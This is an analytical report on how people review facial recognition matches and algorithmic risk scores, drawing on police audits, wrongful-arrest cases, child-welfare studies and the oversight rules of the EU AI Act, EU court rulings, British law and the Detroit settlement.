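The cases of the Baltimore reviewers and the London operator who recognised a mistake became public only because police acted anyway. Most audits and case files are biased towards such cases, because a wrongful arrest leads to a custody record, a lawyer and sometimes a newspaper story, while an officer who doubts a match and drops it may leave no trace. Case files are therefore useful for learning how review fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Unlike experiments, they cover what happens after somebody has looked at the faces: who received the match, whether they checked it against anything else, and what they wrote down.

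Many of these records concern retrospective face search, which police use after a crime to identify someone in a picture. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an investigator sends the picture to a trained colleague, who compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The system returns a list of similar faces. Each face on the list has the same role as an alert, except that an investigator has asked for it. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. An investigator may have days to check a result, unlike an operator at a live camera.

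Police in Britain, New York, Los Angeles and Detroit all say that a match is only a lead and that officers must confirm it by other means before making an arrest. An overlay could help with this check only if officers carry it out.

### What auditors found in the files

Los Angeles had this rule but could not tell whether officers followed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD doesn’t fully track its use of facial recognition, report finds* (2022), the city's police ran nearly 2,000 facial recognition searches in 2021, and about 55% produced a match. Officers filled in a form that recorded who ran each search, why, and the result, but not what happened next. The department's inspector general, Mark Smith, therefore could not say how many of the roughly 1,100 matches had led police to the wrong person.

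New York's police require a second examiner to review each candidate facial recognition match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to an investigator. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* summarises a review of police records that the city's Department of Investigation published in November 2026. The Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Staff in the Intelligence Division, a separate unit, marked about 33% of that division's own searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. Some of those searches may not have broken the written rules, which were ambiguous.

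Police units also failed to document reviews by second examiners. The reviews may have taken place, but without records nobody can calculate how often a second examiner rejected a candidate. Logs from October 2023 to October 2025 show 98 approved requests to search image collections outside the department and no refusals. Every request may have been sound, or staff may not have logged the ones they refused, but the records contain little explanation of the approvals.

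The department's software included editing tools that its policy did not permit, such as a paintbrush, and officials acknowledged that some former examiners had edited images extensively. If an examiner painted in part of a blurred jaw, a heat map overlay could correctly mark the jaw as a reason for the match, but a detective looking at the map would not know that a colleague had drawn part of the jaw. A city law passed in 2025 requires police to keep both the original and the altered picture, so a reviewer could compare them.

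Britain's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined retrospective facial recognition searches at seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the full report as saying that more experienced colleagues generally did. When their checks correct an error, the correction seldom reaches a court or a newspaper.

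LBC reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch makes the stronger claim that some officers treated the system's probability scores as entirely accurate. The two accounts are compatible, since forces kept too few records for inspectors to find every case and the small number is best read as a minimum.

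A Home Office survey gives some idea of how common the misunderstanding is. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that 779 users of the Police National Database replied, 13% of those eligible. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. People interested in the subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the other 87% may know less.

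National rules also require each force to audit 1% of its search records. According to LBC, two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 had sent an incomplete return or none. These figures add up to 43, the number of local forces in England and Wales, so only 12 are known to have audited enough records.

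Even with full compliance, auditors would find few mistakes. British police now make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so a 1% audit would cover about 3,000. If one search in 2,000 ended with the arrest of the wrong person, there would be about 150 such arrests a year, and the audits would include one or two of them on average. An auditor would recognise those only if the file recorded how the case ended. This helps explain why the inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's known racial bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

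*Facial recognition in policing* summarises five audits by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. It reports a documented legal basis for the technology but inconsistent compliance between forces. The audits covered South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* counts 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined responsibilities.

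Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that a later audit of the Metropolitan Police produced 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live face recognition, none of them urgent. The regulator still rated both uses "reasonable", which means that the force has procedures in place to protect personal data. The auditors examined policies, records and interviews but did not test whether matches were right, so a force could earn this rating even if its officers accepted every false match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's joint review, which found retrospective searches in Scotland lawful and ethical, has the same limitation.

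### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Individual cases show what evidence reviewers had. In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had matched his custody photograph with CCTV footage of the burglar. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that he described the man in the footage as about ten years younger than himself, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's investigation.

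Thames Valley Police said that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. The officers made that assessment after the software had proposed the match. In the laboratory, a "same person" label made volunteers more willing to accept a match, so a visual assessment made in this order is a weak check on the software.

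The custody photograph may also have misled the officers. Police took it in 2021, after an earlier mistaken arrest, when Choudhury was a student of about 21. If the officers compared the footage only with this picture, the age gap between Choudhury and the burglar would have looked much smaller than it did on the doorstep.

A map of dissimilar regions might have drawn attention to the nose and lips, but the officers could already see these in both pictures. It would have been more useful to show them the date of the photograph, a note that the 2021 arrest had led to no further action, and the algorithm's error rates by ethnicity. In tests for the Home Office, false positive rates at one setting were 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. An officer who knew this would have had good reason to ask for an alibi before sending anyone to Southampton. An attribution for one match cannot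 show this hundredfold difference, because it appears only across thousands of other searches.

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness in Manhattan, although their own files contained evidence against the facial recognition match. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes a CBS interview in which Williams said that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the suspect was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

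The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented Williams, reconstructed the search from police records. A detective sent the surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match, and she recorded the result. A few hours later she filed another report, saying that she was uploading a possible match from the same section. According to the case management system, this match came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. Anyone who read only the second report would have thought that the Facial Identification Section had identified Williams.

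A heat map of a face cannot show that a person is eight inches taller than the suspect. The detective needed the suspect's description beside the match, and a record showing the first section's result beside the second unit's. The failed search was a reason for care, although it did not prove Williams innocent, because the suspect's photograph might have been missing from the first collection. Police who search one collection after another until they get a match are also more likely to find a lookalike. The Metropolitan Police similarly searches the national database when its own system returns no match, and the regulator found that it had not properly documented this process.

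Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, whom he accuses of relying on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to continue in November 2026. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The claims about Kilmer's conduct remain allegations.

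In this case too, the decisive fact was where the man had been at a particular time, and no explanation of the match could have shown that. Before the detective could apply for a warrant, a prompt could have required him to record where the suspect was at the time of the offence. This would have been cruder than an explanation but probably more effective.

These cases can't show how often reviewers fail. The Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, but dividing seven by the number of searches would not give an error rate, because the count leaves out people with other lawyers, people who pleaded guilty, and people who never learned that software had picked them out. The cases also don't show how many false candidates reviewers rejected.

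### How often staff overrule risk scores

The closest measurement of whether reviewers reject the right outputs from a model comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners take calls from people who suspect a child is being abused or neglected, and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A model calculates the score from government records about the family. Some very high scores lead to an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to avoid one.

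*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions that screeners made when a technical fault had miscalculated some of a model's inputs, making the scores they saw too high or too low. The researchers compared these scores with ones recalculated from the correct inputs. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

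The screeners heard what the caller said had happened to the child, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If the software gave a low score to a family with a long history of removals, a screener could read about those removals and distrust the score. They did this without any on-screen explanation of the score.

Staff who ignored the score completely would have produced a similar pattern, because both their decisions and the correct score would have followed the facts of the case. But the researchers also found that screeners' decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff did not ignore it completely. A more serious limit is that the study called a score "wrong" when it differed from the one the model should have produced, not when the model misjudged the danger to a child. The study therefore shows that people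 can notice the effects of bad data, but gives less evidence that they can notice a bad model.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), another study of the county's screeners, compared their decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation was 9% with the screeners' judgement and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. This shows that the screeners' overrides had an effect, but it doesn't prove that each changed decision was correct.

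Two reports from Spain found that staff rarely overrode software risk assessments. Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The software assigns a risk level from a questionnaire that an officer fills in. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, and they kept it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff overrode its result in about 3% of cases.

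Those numbers look like overreliance, but an override rate cannot establish it. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that staff override and *t* the share of right outputs that they override, then

override rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *t*

The Allegheny study is more informative than the Spanish override rates because it compares how staff treated wrong and right scores, while the Spanish rates combine the two. If a tenth of the outputs were wrong, staff who overrode 41% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones would have an override rate of 5%. Staff who overrode 5% of cases at random would have the same rate.

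Reviewers in Spain may also have less reason to disagree with the software. A VioGén officer supplies the answers from which it calculates the risk level, so the result already reflects much of what the officer knows. An officer who thinks the level is too low might also change an answer, which would not count as an override. In Allegheny, the model did not use the caller's account, so the screener had an independent source of information.

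An examiner who compares two faces is closer to the VioGén officer, because the software has already used the same two pictures. A detective who can phone an employer or check a suspect's height is closer to the Allegheny screener. That comparison is limited, because a screener had to consider every call, with or without a score. A detective may first hear of a suspect from the software, and then has no earlier opinion to compare with the match.

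### Green and Elish on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, such as recognise an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch the errors.

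Allegheny's screeners treated wrong scores differently from right ones, which counts against the first step as a general rule. It does little to weaken the second. Each override protected one family from a wrong score but did not fix the calculation that produced it. A county could also cite its screeners' good judgement as a reason to keep a tool that needed fixing, and their good work would then make the system look safer than it was.

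Thames Valley Police's statement fits Green's argument more closely. The force defended both the arrest and its use of the software by presenting the officers' visual assessment as the basis for the arrest, even though that assessment had failed to protect Choudhury.

Oversight rules don't always work in an agency's favour, though. Osorio's complaint relies on the Florence police's own policy that a match is only a lead, so a court can measure the detective's conduct against that policy. In Detroit, three people whom police had misidentified sued the city, and a settlement in 2024 led to stricter rules. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, and that only one of the nine produced a lead. Detroit already had a rule against arresting someone on a match alone when police arrested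 Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, in 2023, but people outside the department could not enforce limits on the police until later.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the case. Los Angeles could not have met this standard in 2022, because it did not know how its matches had turned out. To meet it, New York would need the missing records of second examiners' reviews.

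Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. After a failure, she argues, the operator takes the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish develops the idea through accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

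Her account applies to people who are blamed for something they didn't control. If the allegations against Kilmer are true, he doesn't fit it well, because nothing in the software stopped a detective from finding out where Osorio had been. A face examiner would fit better if a court blamed them for accepting a convincing lookalike when somebody else had chosen the threshold, the photographs and the time allowed for each search.

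Allegheny's screeners could not see or correct the scoring fault, but they had enough other information to notice some of its effects. If a child had come to harm after a falsely low score, an inquiry could have pointed out that screeners sometimes resisted such scores and asked why this screener had not. Evidence that people catch some errors can make it easier to blame them for the rest. An explanation overlay could add to this problem, because an organisation that has displayed the reasons for a score can argue that the operator should have known better, whether or not anyone could have recognised the mistake from the display.

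### Workload, blame and the people who set the threshold

If a second examiner spent ten minutes checking each of the Facial Identification Section's 26,000 analyses, the work would take about 4,300 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs. A force as large as New York's therefore cannot easily blame missing records on a lack of staff. Corroboration takes much longer than this second check, and investigators have to do it alongside their other cases. Biometric Update notes that less experienced British investigators, who least understand the limits of a match, are more likely to request a search.

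Accepting the output also tends to be easier than rejecting it. In Allegheny County, a screener could follow a default investigation alone but needed a supervisor to prevent one. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used the county's tool. They found that organisational pressure and incentives influenced how far workers relied on the score, as did workers' knowledge of a family and their beliefs about what the tool could do.

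Fear of discipline can outweigh anything on the screen. Suppose an operator thinks only of their own career. Write *a* for the penalty for accepting a false match and *d* for the penalty for dismissing a true one. The operator does better by accepting whenever the chance that the match is true is greater than

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

If wrongly accepting a match and wrongly dismissing one carry the same penalty, the operator should accept matches that are more likely true than false. If managers punish a wrong dismissal nine times as severely as a wrong acceptance, the operator should accept any match with more than a 10% chance of being true. An overlay that lowered the operator's confidence from 90% to 30% would then be very informative but would not change the decision. Real operators also care about the people they might send officers to arrest, but a manager who wants them to use an explanation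 has to make acting on it safe for them.

Some complaints reach the people who set thresholds. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm behind the Police National Database, at the threshold then in use, produced more false positives for some demographic groups than for others. Police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after operational feedback from police.

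Officers had successfully challenged the system, but they wanted it to return more matches. Investigators with unsolved cases notice when a search returns nothing and have reason to complain, but nobody notices the false matches that a higher threshold prevents, including the people who would have been affected. A force could correct some of this imbalance by counting the candidates that reviewers reject and the arrests that end without charge, and sending both figures to whoever chooses the threshold.

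In 2022, New York's police department rejected recommendations to record image editing, but the city council made similar requirements law in 2025. Choudhury is seeking compensation and wants the police to disclose how many mistaken arrests have involved face recognition. He worries about another match because officers took a second custody photograph when they arrested him.

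## What the law requires of reviewers and explanations

A rule that a face match is only a lead protects people if someone can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act makes parts of human review a legal duty, in some cases for the companies that supply high-risk AI systems (providers) and in others for the organisations that use them (deployers). The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on opaque scores under older laws. In London and Detroit, people whom police had wrongly identified went to court, with very different results.

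The AI Act's oversight rules cover only part of AI surveillance. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database) and several police uses, such as assessing how reliable evidence is. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and software that spots abandoned bags or crowded platforms doesn't clearly fit any entry. The oversight rules therefore cover face recognition, where evidence on explanation overlays is thinnest, but mostly don't cover the fraud desks that supplied much of that evidence.

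A high-risk label doesn't make a system lawful, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) point out. For example, a separate article bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except in listed cases.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the oversight rule as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

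Under clause (a), reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For face alerts, this would include understanding how error rates vary with lighting, image quality and ethnicity. An overlay on a single alert can't show these patterns, so the provider has to explain them in training or elsewhere on the dashboard. A briefing that calls the software "100% effective", as one did in London in 2018, hides the limitations that reviewers need to understand.

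Clause (b) requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Participants in the face-matching experiments knew exactly how accurate the software was and still accepted its mistakes, and nothing suggests that a warning in a manual would be more effective.

Clause (c), on interpreting the output correctly, comes closest to covering explanation overlays. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", but only as an example of what to take into account. It requires correct interpretation without specifying how to achieve it. A provider could arguably comply with a well-explained similarity score and no heat map. A provider that adds SHAP bars might still fail to comply if operators think the bars show what would have cleared the alert.

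Under clause (d), an overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding an output can be very different from reversing it. The London operator who rejected the match with a schoolboy disregarded the output, but officers had already stopped the boy and nobody could reverse that. The clause also deals only with the system and does not mention the manager who punishes a wrong dismissal more harshly than a wrong acceptance.

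Clause (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, such as a stop button. The officer in Cannes who received an alert every 30 seconds could have stopped them with such a button, but would have lost the useful alerts too.

None of the five clauses requires that operators be able to raise a threshold, or that anyone respond when an operator reports a pattern of bad alerts. Article 14 provides much more support for overriding or stopping a system than for contesting it.

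The law also doesn't say how good oversight must be to count as effective. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, in which the person recognises and overrides bad outputs. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. A stop button and an override are enough for a takeover. Error detection also depends on whether people can see the errors. Few of the experiments with explanations reached synergy.

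### Two people for one match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 73, an explanatory note to the Act, says that the two may work for the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

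The rule requires both people to agree. In the calculation based on the label experiment, requiring agreement let through far fewer false matches than a single reviewer did, but also fewer true ones. The rule would prohibit the practice in Romford, where either the control room or a street officer could start a stop. The reduction in false matches depends on the two people reviewing "separately", because a second reviewer who already knows the first one's answer tends to lean towards it. A dashboard that displays "confirmed by operator 1" would therefore weaken the check.

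The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't grant itself this exception because it has to come from the law. But a country could legislate broadly enough to exempt the organisations with the most power to act on a match, while a stadium operator would still need two people for the check.

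### What deployers owe their operators

Providers must supply a system that people can oversee, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Each of these requirements could have changed something in the cases described earlier. The Paris police gave operators about two hours of software training. Street officers in London overruled the control room, so its operators lacked authority in practice. The article doesn't define "support", which could mean enough time for each alert, a colleague to consult, or protection for somebody who dismisses a match in good faith. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

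Deployers must monitor the system too. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend its use. An operator's complaint could give them that reason. This is the nearest the Act comes to letting an operator contest a system, although the deployer decides whether the complaint is serious enough and does not have to reply to the operator. Police do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

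For retrospective face searches, Article 26 has rules of its own:

- Police searching for a suspect must request authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective facts linked to the offence.
- They must document every search in the police file and report on their use of the technology each year.
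- They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the system's output.

Complete files would help auditors. In New York, auditors could not tell whether second examiners had reviewed matches. The ban on decisions based solely on a match is harder to apply. Thames Valley Police said its officers' own visual assessment led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest. If a European court accepted a similar defence, a force could satisfy the rule by having an officer look at the two pictures the software had already compared.

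### Start dates and unfinished guidance

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | From 2 December 2027 |
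| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older system for private use | Only after a significant change in its design |

A system counts as older if it reached the market or entered service before the relevant start date. A police force that installs face recognition in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, and a private company that did the same could run its system indefinitely if the design stayed much the same.

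No adopted standard or EU guideline defines a sufficient explanation. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, says that people must be able to interpret both a system's reasoning and its results. This goes further than clause (c), which mentions only output, but the guideline is not binding. Its worked examples are a system for granting aid and an insulin pump, so it offers little help with designing an alert screen. One of its measures for raising awareness is "forced error", which appears to be related to the test pairs that White and colleagues recommended for passport checks.

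A European standard on human oversight is further along. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has sections on testing for automation bias, helping people interpret outputs, and disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs as separate functions. For remote biometric identification, it covers the independence of reviewers and technical ways to stop unreviewed matches from going further. Such controls would address the problem in Romford, where phone-sized devices showed street officers each alert before the control room had judged it. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 for two months of public comment, and the text may still change.

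The standard will matter most for how organisations prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. The choice of test could decide whether an overlay passes. The TreeSHAP display in the 2022 fraud trial would have met a checklist item for "interpretation tool provided", but the trial found no significant improvement in analysts' decisions over the score alone.

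### Three rulings from the EU Court of Justice

European judges had dealt with opaque scores before the AI Act existed. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights organisation challenged the rules under which governments screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the data with databases and "pre-determined" criteria, and staff must review every match individually before passing it on. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six matches were wrong, a precision of no more than about 17%.

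The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention. It also reasoned that, because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the human review pointless and deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to argue that the match was discriminatory.

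A model that a supplier trains once and then freezes doesn't change its own criteria, so the ban may not cover it, but the Court's concern about opacity would still apply. A SHAP chart only partly addresses that concern. It shows why one score was high, within the limits of any attribution method, but a passenger who alleges discrimination needs to know how the system treats different groups.

The judgment also requires governments to give reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking a match, and authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. Article 14, by contrast, enables an operator to reject an output but doesn't require others to respect the rejection.

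*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned reviewers who hardly ever disagree with an automated score. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave an applicant a low score, and a lender refused the loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could say it had made no decision.

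For alerts, this means that having a person at the end of the process does not automatically make the decision human. A shop that ejects everyone a face recognition supplier flags could be drawing strongly on the supplier's matches. But frequent agreement alone is poor evidence of such reliance, as it was for the Spanish override rates. Even a perfect reviewer of the Western Australian alerts would have agreed with the software 97% of the time. To apply the test fairly to such a system, a court would need to know how reviewers treated wrong alerts.

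In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement.

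The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which is very close to a counterfactual. The Court tied the right to explanation to the customer's ability to express a view and contest the decision, the same purpose Wachter and colleagues had in mind. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or somebody else's personal data must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

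This approach suits credit checks and payments better than face recognition, because a customer can correct a recorded income, but learning that a narrower jaw would have prevented a match doesn't help the person matched. The ruling also interprets the GDPR, which does not govern police investigations. A separate EU directive covers those and gives people weaker rights to information.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

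Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament did not define "meaningful" exactly. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

When a significant decision fails the test, people have a right to receive information, make representations, have a human intervene, and contest the outcome. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision.

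Under this test, if an operator's review of a face alert counts as meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the person flagged loses the statutory right to contest it under these rules. A force therefore has a reason to overstate its operators' role, and preventing this depends heavily on how strictly "meaningful" is interpreted. An operator who accepts every match within two seconds ought to fail the test. The Act does not make clear whether an operator who looks carefully but is no better at matching faces than a student should fail too.

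The courts have looked more closely at who goes on a watchlist and where police put the cameras. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had left both decisions too much to individual officers. It also found that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, partly because people also make mistakes in identification.

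*Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (High Court of Justice, 2026) summarises the judgment of 21 April 2026 in the next major challenge to police use of live face recognition. Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the technology. The court rejected their claim. The policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also sets rules for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The court found that together these limits were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

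The court's decision was narrower than the one reported in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), which said the court had ruled the technology's use lawful. The claimants had not argued that live face recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty that had succeeded in *Bridges*. The court also refused to admit expert reports on how effective the cameras were and how much of London they could cover, because neither would settle whether the policy was lawful. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. One of them is whether operators can recognise a false match.

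The ruling also did not decide whether police treated Thompson properly, because officers stopped him in February 2024 and the case concerned only a policy that the force adopted the following September. The software had matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. It would have been hard for any overlay to help with that alert, because a map of similar regions would have marked features the brothers really share.

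On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants' case was set to go to appeal. The government is preparing a new legal framework for the technology and has held a consultation on it. In October 2026, the Home Office was still asking its scientific ethics advisers to examine how police should put face recognition into practice, according to Eurasia Review. A new statute could set standards for reviewers as well as for watchlists and locations, which would fill the gap the court left.

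### Independent evidence in Detroit

Detroit's police accepted a much more specific rule in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers had arrested in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. Eurasia Review describes the main terms. Detectives may not put someone in a line-up solely because the software suggested them. They also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up that followed from it. They must document reliable evidence independent of the match, and a supervisor must review it. The city also agreed to audit older cases, and the federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

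The rule on line-ups deals with a weakness in ordinary human review. When a witness picks an innocent lookalike from a line-up, the identification is not independent evidence, though it may seem to be, because the software chose whom the witness saw. A detective's comparison of the two photographs depends on the software's choice in the same way.

Eurasia Review turns the Detroit terms into a general test of whether reliable evidence would still link a person to the offence if the software's suggestion were removed from the file. The published accounts of Choudhury's arrest mention no such evidence. Removing the suggestion would not have affected his alibi, which an officer could have checked without knowing how the algorithm worked.

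| Rule | What it requires | Would comparing the same two photographs again be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people separately confirm a remote biometric match before any action | Yes, if both do it separately |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No adverse legal decision based solely on a retrospective match | Unclear |
| British Act of 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards for the person affected | Unclear |
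| Detroit settlement | Independent evidence and a supervisor's review before police seek a warrant | No |

Detroit's rule suits investigations better than live street cameras. In a retrospective search, the software may give police their first suspect, and they then have to find out whether that person did anything. Police usually use live cameras to look for someone they already have grounds to stop, so they need to check whether the passer-by is that person. Identity documents are the natural independent evidence for this. Thompson showed officers several, and an equivalent rule for live alerts would have to specify when such documents are enough to end the stop.

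### When the person flagged wants to object

An operator can override an alert in seconds, with the score on the screen, but the person in the picture can challenge it only after finding out that it exists, and often never finds out. Nobody tells passers-by about alerts that the operator dismisses, and nobody tells innocent people that they appeared in the candidate list of a retrospective search.

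Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when they use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about them. For police systems, it refers instead to the police directive, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. People can learn from a sign near a camera that they may be scanned, but not that the software has matched them to the wrong person.

Someone who does find out may have a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to people affected by a deployer's decision if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's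 role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

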